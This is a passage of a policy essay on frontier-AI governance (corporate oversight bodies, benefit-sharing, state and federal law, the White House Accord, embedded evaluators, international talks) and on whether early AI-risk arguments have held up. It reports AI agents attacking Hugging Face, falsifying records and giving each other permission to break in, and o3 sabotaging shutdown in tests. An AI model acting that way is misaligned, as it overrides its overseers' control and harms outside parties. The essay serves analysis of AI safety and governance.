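The conditions also mention releasing a model but not training one. Because the committee oversees development as well as deployment, it could argue that stopping a training run is a safeguard it may require, but it would have to win that argument against a company with a great deal of money at stake. The omission matters more than it did in 2019, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when there was no release to halt.

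The committee has little separation from the company it oversees. Its chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, sits only on the nonprofit's board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all the other nonprofit directors, including the committee's other three members, would also serve on the company's board at first. One of these directors was due to give up the company seat within a year. OpenAI says the boards overlap to avoid "fragmented governance", but a committee needs some separation to overrule the people it works with.

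Since 2024 the committee, together with the full board, has been able to delay a release, as The Decoder reported at the time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever used this power. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that its proceedings were confidential and declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) describes this as the company's own choice. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes hold a model back, but it doesn't show what would happen if the committee wanted to stop a release and Altman did not.

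A committee can also act only on what people tell it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees aren't allowed to hold the company's stock directly, so they shouldn't profit from a decision to take risks. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) describes how the trust fits into the structure Anthropic disclosed when it filed to go public on 26 October 2026.

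The trust elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single special share in their holding company's name. Public shareholders therefore have almost no control. The founders lose control only if the number of them in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

This protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to move faster, since even one who bought every share on the market couldn't force it to release a model. But the trustees can't stop a project by themselves. They would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule or dismiss Amodei. He would still have his part of the founders' vote, and most of the staff might support him, as most of OpenAI's staff supported Altman.

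The trust has used its power to choose directors, including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. There is no public sign that the trustees or the board have ever stopped a project, and the decision to delay Anthropic's next training run appears to have come from management. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it, so the trust's independence depends partly on who has to agree to an amendment.

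Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a stronger statement than most chief executives have made. But the people best placed to reach that conclusion have spent years building the company on the opposite belief, and most of their wealth is in its shares.

The other large developers have given outsiders less power to stop a project. DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014, but Google never disclosed the board's members. DeepMind then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so the board can't easily overrule him.

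### What happened to sharing the benefits?

These structures also determine who gets the profits. Bostrom had advised developers to commit to sharing the gains from superintelligence early, while nobody knew who would win the race to build it. Building on this idea, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed a contract in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) that would bind a company to give away part of any extremely large profits, for instance those above 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

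Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company has promised a fifth of any annual profit above 1 per cent of that output. It owes nothing on its first $1 trillion of profit. If it earns $1.5 trillion, it owes a fifth of the extra $500 billion, or $100 billion. The oil company Saudi Aramco earned about $161 billion in 2022, one of the largest annual profits in history, and would have owed nothing.

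Signing such a contract costs a company little, because it will probably never earn that much. But a company that did become so rich would have strong reasons to move its profits elsewhere or fight the contract in court, and might be powerful enough to succeed. No leading AI company has announced that it has signed one.

OpenAI had already adopted something similar. Under its 2019 structure, its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Later investors negotiated their own limits, and *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now".

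OpenAI removed the profit caps in its 2025 restructuring. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes Altman's explanation that the caps made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate. OpenAI also faced pressure from investors. Obsolete notes that those in its last two funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if the company did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines.

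In place of the excess profits, the Foundation received 26 per cent of the company, then worth about $130 billion. Which arrangement is better for the public depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose that the old caps had added up to $1 trillion across all investors:

| If the company turned out to be worth | The nonprofit would get, under the caps | The nonprofit would get, from a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
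| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The real figures would differ, because issuing new shares reduces the Foundation's percentage and a separate agreement gives it extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The stake is still worth more than the caps were if OpenAI is an ordinary success, and less if it becomes extraordinarily rich, which is the case Bostrom was worried about. The commitment was in signed contracts, but it falls well short of the fourth grade of uptake because OpenAI abandoned it before it had cost any investor money.

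McKay reports in *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* that the Foundation has set aside $25 billion for medical research and for "AI resilience", which means helping society withstand AI's risks. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and can do so without losing their special vote. This is generous, but it is charity, so the donors decide who benefits. Bostrom wanted everyone to share in the gains as a matter of fairness, and none of these arrangements gives people outside the companies a claim to those gains.

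### What the law requires

Frontier developers now face three main laws written with them in mind.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Penalties and powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Test these models, assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure, report serious incidents | The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
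| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties falling on those with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same companies as SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report safety incidents within 72 hours | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

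None of these laws expressly lets an authority halt training. The EU's is the strongest, because the Commission can take a model off the European market, but it generally doesn't cover research and development before a company puts a model on the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, so officials could learn about a powerful model before its training ends.

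The American laws mostly require companies to write down their own rules and follow them. Before 2026, a company that ignored its published framework risked only embarrassment, but now it can be fined. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Several of the incidents of 2026 began with internal use. But a company can still rewrite its framework, and a $1 million fine is trivial for a business that spends billions on computing power.

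Legislators in California and New York tried to go further and give somebody a clear legal basis for stopping a model, but those provisions didn't become law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have let the attorney general ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred. New York's legislature included a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases in the RAISE Act, which it passed in 2025, but the changes the governor negotiated removed the ban.

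Opponents of SB 1047 had a serious argument. There was no agreed way to measure whether a model's risk was unreasonable, so a court or an official would have had to guess, and a wrong guess could have kept a useful model off the market. A company making the decision faces the same uncertainty, but it also has a financial reason to guess that its model is safe.

### The US government stops a model

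In 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a model without any of these laws. In June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework", under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

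Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals. That gives officials great leverage over a company whose customers and staff come from all over the world. Governments had blocked AI products before, as when Italy's privacy regulator kept ChatGPT out of the country for about a month in 2023. But the American action in June is the clearest case so far of a government taking frontier models off the market against their developer's wishes.

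Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials would approve access customer by customer. By August OpenAI was telling the White House about its plans in advance. An official told Axios that the company had voluntarily disclosed its plan to delay Astra.

This looks a little like the federal board Posner wanted, but without its procedures. Its reviewers would have judged projects by a legal standard, the risk to human survival. The administration has published no such standard, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its framework. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell a safety decision from a political one, which is a concern when the company affected is led by someone Basu describes as a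 "MAGA bogeyman".

Export controls are also a poor tool for stopping dangerous development, because they restrict who may receive a model, and a company can comply while it keeps training the next one domestically. In August, some members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

### The White House Accord

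The administration chose a gentler approach in the autumn. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of its text, which commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control:

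1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep the model from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

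The accord has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

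The accord improves on the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 by covering training as well as release and asking for an independent check. But all four layers are about whether a company's controls work as the company intends, so a company whose own rules were too weak could satisfy every layer. None of them sets a level of risk at which a company must stop, or requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

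### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord asks by admitting embedded evaluators. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access similar to its employees'. It compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

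OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI systems (Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is a big improvement on what outsiders had before. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it had three people at OpenAI for six days, after the attack had happened. A resident evaluator might have noticed in May that agents were exchanging messages, and could have asked why nobody was acting on it. Evaluators can also report on judgments that companies used to make alone, such as whether Astra's safeguards were good enough for a model at the Critical level.

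Bank examiners work for public agencies that can order a bank to end an unsafe practice, and the bank can't ask them to leave. If a training run alarmed METR's staff, they could warn the company and then the public, but they couldn't stop it, and the run might be over before their report came out. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which examines many American models by agreement with their developers, couldn't stop a run either.

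Some evaluators might not want a veto. If they could block a release, companies would be more careful about what to show them, and a small nonprofit would have to defend decisions worth billions of dollars. It may be better for evaluators to supply the facts and for a government to act on them. Banking supervision and aviation safety work this way, but doing the same for AI would require an agency with clear authority over it, which the United States doesn't have. Amodei wants Congress to write embedded evaluators into law, along with his proposed limits on the speed of development.

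### Between governments

A national regulator can stop only the projects in its own country. The early writers' more ambitious proposal was a single international project, which would have no competitor to race against. The precedent from nuclear weapons is discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed to place dangerous nuclear work under an international authority and eventually give up its own bombs, but the Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to accept inspections before the Americans disarmed.

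OpenAI's leaders endorsed a version of this in May 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever suggested governments might set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or agree to limit how fast AI capability grew each year. They thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability and could restrict how the developer deployed its system. No government has taken up the joint project, and OpenAI spent the following years building its own AI systems.

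After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

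An incident channel is worth having because a quick explanation could prevent retaliation if, for example, a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese computers by accident. But it works only after something has gone wrong, whereas partners in a joint project could object before a dangerous training run began. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*), but he has no power to impose one.

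Goertzel and Pitt predicted part of this difficulty in 2012. They thought, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy, that governments might not regulate AGI until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made it obvious to everyone that AGI was possible. They warned that full AGI might then arrive before diplomats could finish a treaty. The events of 2026 have drawn presidents' attention, but arms control agreements usually take years to negotiate, and Anthropic thinks AI could be designing its own successors by 2028.

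Verification is the other obstacle, since neither government will want foreign inspectors in its best laboratories. Carl Shulman, who helped develop the 2013 model of the race, had suggested using AI systems as the inspectors. An AI system could examine everything in a secret facility and reveal only whether it had found a violation. But both governments would have to trust the inspector, and AI companies do not yet know how to stop their own agents from falsifying records.

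## Did the early proposals rest on a correct picture of AI?

Ignoring the early advice would matter less if it had been meant for a kind of AI that nobody built. The people who gave it expected progress to be sudden, one team to reach superintelligence first, designers to choose the system's goals, and the system to seek resources and protect itself. Some of these expectations have proved much more accurate than others.

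### Sudden progress

AI has improved quickly since then, but without the sudden jump that many feared. Go programs did make such a jump. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) says that within a year, they went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Language models have instead spent years being worse than experts at some tasks and better at others, which has given people time to study them.

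Good's feedback loop has partly started, though. In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck ahead. Salvaggio (2026) is more sceptical in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, noting that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted the most useful evidence.

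A doubling of progress may also understate AI's contribution. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI speeds up research work but doesn't supply more chips. Under the formula that Tadepalli used for Anthropic's research, doubling progress with the same chips would take about 3.5 times as much labour. Sotala and Yampolskiy had warned against taking comfort from an early doubling like this one.

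Other evidence suggests that AI is still far from improving itself unaided. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the gain from the human technique, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

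The start-up Weco had one AI agent rewrite another's code for eight days, and the result beat a version that engineers had refined for two years, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese article on self-improving AI. But *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (虎嗅网, 2026) points out that nobody has shown the improved agent to be better at making the next improvement, which is necessary for the gains to compound. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the research, also found no proof that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

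Forecasters still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is in the next few years. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives one before 2029 a chance of about 20 per cent, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human preferences and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that if nobody slows down there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. The early writers paid too little attention to the long period of gradual progress, but it is too soon to say that they were wrong about how that period ends.

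### A single leading team

The assumption that a single project would suddenly pull away from the rest of the world has held up worst. Hanson, who doubted it, was closer to the truth. Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months. Frontier models also need far more computing power than a small charity could buy, so the Singularity Institute could not have built one as it originally planned.

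A small lead could still become decisive. If AI made the leader's research ten times faster, a three-month head start would be worth two and a half years of work at the old pace. Theft could also wipe out the lead. Christiano wants companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets, because China might otherwise steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Having several close competitors makes the advice to avoid a race more important than it was in 2014. It also means that one careful team can't count on finishing first, so advice on how such a team should proceed matters less.

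### Goals chosen by designers

Nobody writes a modern model's goals in code. Like Pachocki, MIRI now describes AI systems as "grown". It quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton saying that designing a learning algorithm is a bit like designing the principle of evolution. People understand the algorithm, but not exactly how the network it produces works.

This has made the problem easier in one respect, because language models learn from ordinary text what people usually mean. A model asked to make people happy is unlikely to think they want smiling mechanical dolls. But MIRI thinks the change has made the problem harder overall. It distinguishes outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which means getting the chosen goal into the system. The early writers worried mostly about outer alignment, but if MIRI is right, developers cannot yet reliably give a system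 any goal they choose.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though nobody had given them that goal. This counts against the view of some sceptics that AI was safe because it had no written goal. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On*, for example, argued that people have to put goals into software and that nothing in the code amounts to desire or intent.

### Resources and self-preservation

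In tests, some AI models have resisted being switched off, as Omohundro's imaginary chess robot would. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs even when it was told to allow it, and much more often without that instruction. The test was artificial, but OpenAI's agents broke into real servers a year later.

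MIRI explains such behaviour without supposing that AI has humanlike desires. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but when its opponent blocks one plan to win, it finds another. MIRI argues that an AI needs the same persistence to finish a long and difficult task, and that it would treat a person trying to stop it like any other obstacle.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Omohundro's, that agents sometimes gain access or resist interruption when this helps with their current task. No known incident shows an AI system pursuing one goal across many unrelated tasks or gathering resources without limit, and some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. Training that rewards persistence might explain most of what happened, without any general law about intelligent agents. This explanation is not very reassuring, because companies will keep training for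 persistence as long as customers want AI to finish long tasks.

### Is the old problem still unsolved?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They think the central problem has stayed the same even though the technology has changed. MIRI makes a similar case in *The Problem*, using an analogy with evolution. Natural selection in effect trained our ancestors only to pass on their genes. It gave people a taste for sugar and fat because that taste once went with good nutrition, but the same taste now leads them to eat junk food. Training may likewise give an AI goals that merely coincide with good behaviour in the situations the training covers.

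Developers usually fix such faults by trial and error, but they might not get a second try with a system strong enough to resist correction. Penalising suspicious thoughts during training may only teach a model to hide them. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively and soon.

The best evidence against this view would be a reliable way to read a model's goals from its inner workings, followed by several generations of stronger models whose goals stayed as intended. Nobody has this evidence yet. Weaker evidence includes the low misbehaviour score of Anthropic's largest model and the fact that current AIs mostly treat people well. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how much we can infer about far more powerful systems from how well current AIs treat people.

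Pessimists think an AI system's good behaviour reveals little, because a system with bad goals would have reason to behave well until it could win. This view is coherent, but good behaviour can hardly ever count as evidence against it. Even people who do not share MIRI's confidence can find the state of the field worrying. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes that AI will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

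### Did people have to build AI to learn what to fix?

Many developers think the early proposals rested on a correct picture of AI. MIRI's 2014 agenda discussed how an AI should recognise diamond if its model of physics changed. It did not discuss agents that falsify their records or give each other permission to break into a company, which people discovered by running agents. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argued for "limited rules while we learn" whether there is evidence for stronger ones. Amodei also thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, which would leave little time to learn.

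This approach would fail if a fault first appeared in a disaster too big to recover from, or if developers did not act on smaller warnings. No such disaster has happened, but OpenAI missed the early signs of the attack on Hugging Face. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already said in 2012 that isolation and monitoring were important, so nobody needed the attack to learn that.

Amodei's change of mind is better evidence for learning by building. In January he thought much stronger action would need stronger evidence of imminent danger. In September he called on the industry to slow down, citing the attack.

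### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of the early picture. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and compare AI to electricity. They expect its economic and social effects to take decades, because people have to turn new methods into products and then reorganise their work around them.

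Electricity did little to raise factories' productivity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned the buildings and the way people worked in them. Products that perform well in tests can also fail in use. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Although 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, its use accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

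A sudden economy-wide jump in output or unemployment would count against this view. None has occurred, but the forecast covers decades, so it has hardly been tested. The events of 2026 are harder to reconcile with another of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, not development. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during an internal test. AI developers have also adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electricity. By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems.

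Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the attack did limited damage and that ordinary security measures would probably have prevented it. They also say their argument for slow effects holds however fast AI methods improve. Both points are reasonable, but neither helps much if the improved methods are dangerous before anyone sells them.

### Is alignment the wrong goal?

The physicist Michael Nielsen takes superintelligence seriously but thinks people worry too much about whether it will escape control. He sees a deeper danger in the power its knowledge would give anyone. Quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons, and nobody could have gained the understanding behind one without also gaining the understanding behind the other. AI might similarly uncover what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could kill most of humanity.

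Some people would use the dangerous knowledge that AI could provide. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about an apocalypse in the 1990s and made large amounts of nerve gas, but its attacks killed only dozens of people. AI could supply the competence that such groups lack. A company can train its own models to refuse dangerous requests, but others can remove the refusals from an open model. Nielsen thinks much alignment research does harm overall, because it makes AI easier to sell and so makes dangerous knowledge available sooner.

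His argument would look weaker if defences kept up with new means of attack as AI improved. The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 are mixed evidence on this. The models found the weaknesses while doing what researchers asked, so their obedience did not make the knowledge harmless. But the companies warned the government first, replacement standards already existed, and nobody has yet found a recipe for ruin.

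Even if Nielsen is right about dangerous knowledge, alignment could still be essential. AI systems that ran enough robots and infrastructure could kill people without inventing a new weapon, and AI that people could trust would make it easier to build the defences he wants.

### What did Bostrom change?

Bostrom now trusts companies more than he used to. In 2014 he wanted superintelligence to benefit everyone but said little about how to arrange it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggests letting companies develop AGI under government rules while people and governments around the world buy shares in them. He calls this "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold the view with great conviction.

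He argues that property law is well established, while a new international body would take years to set up. Rivals who own shares would also have less reason to race or sabotage the project. If the United States nationalised AGI instead, about 96 per cent of the world's people would have no stake in it. He admits that a fast takeoff would move too quickly for ordinary regulation, so officials might have to work inside the company. Ideally, he would spread both profits and votes widely, whereas Anthropic's share sale spreads mainly the profits.

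The 2026 paper on timing is more surprising. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive will eventually die without it. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

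(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Any risk below about 97 per cent then passes the test. But if success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Waiting can make sense if safety research is reducing the risk. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the annual death rate now, *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which the risk falls. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches

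(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent. If it falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year, people should wait about nine years, until it is 19 per cent. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, they should wait less than two years. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, they should launch at once, because waiting would lose more through ordinary deaths than it gained in safety.

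Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for perhaps months or a few years, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In 2014 he had stressed having control methods ready beforehand, so this brings him closer to developers who favour learning by building. He also warns that a badly timed pause could discredit later ones or push the work into military programmes.

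The plan depends on the leader being able to stop at the right moment. A company with a lead of only a few months could not pause for several years without help from its rivals or a government. In the model, all the danger from AI also comes at a single launch, a simplification that Bostrom acknowledges. In 2026 the most serious known incident happened before any launch, so even the pause could be dangerous.

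In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". But Bostrom's paper counts only the interests of people alive today. In a note introducing it, he says he had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but left that for future work that "might never get done". In 2003 he had argued that the interests of future generations could in theory justify very long delays. Anyone who gives those generations much weight should accept far less risk than 97 per cent, and nothing in the paper shows that Bostrom disagrees.
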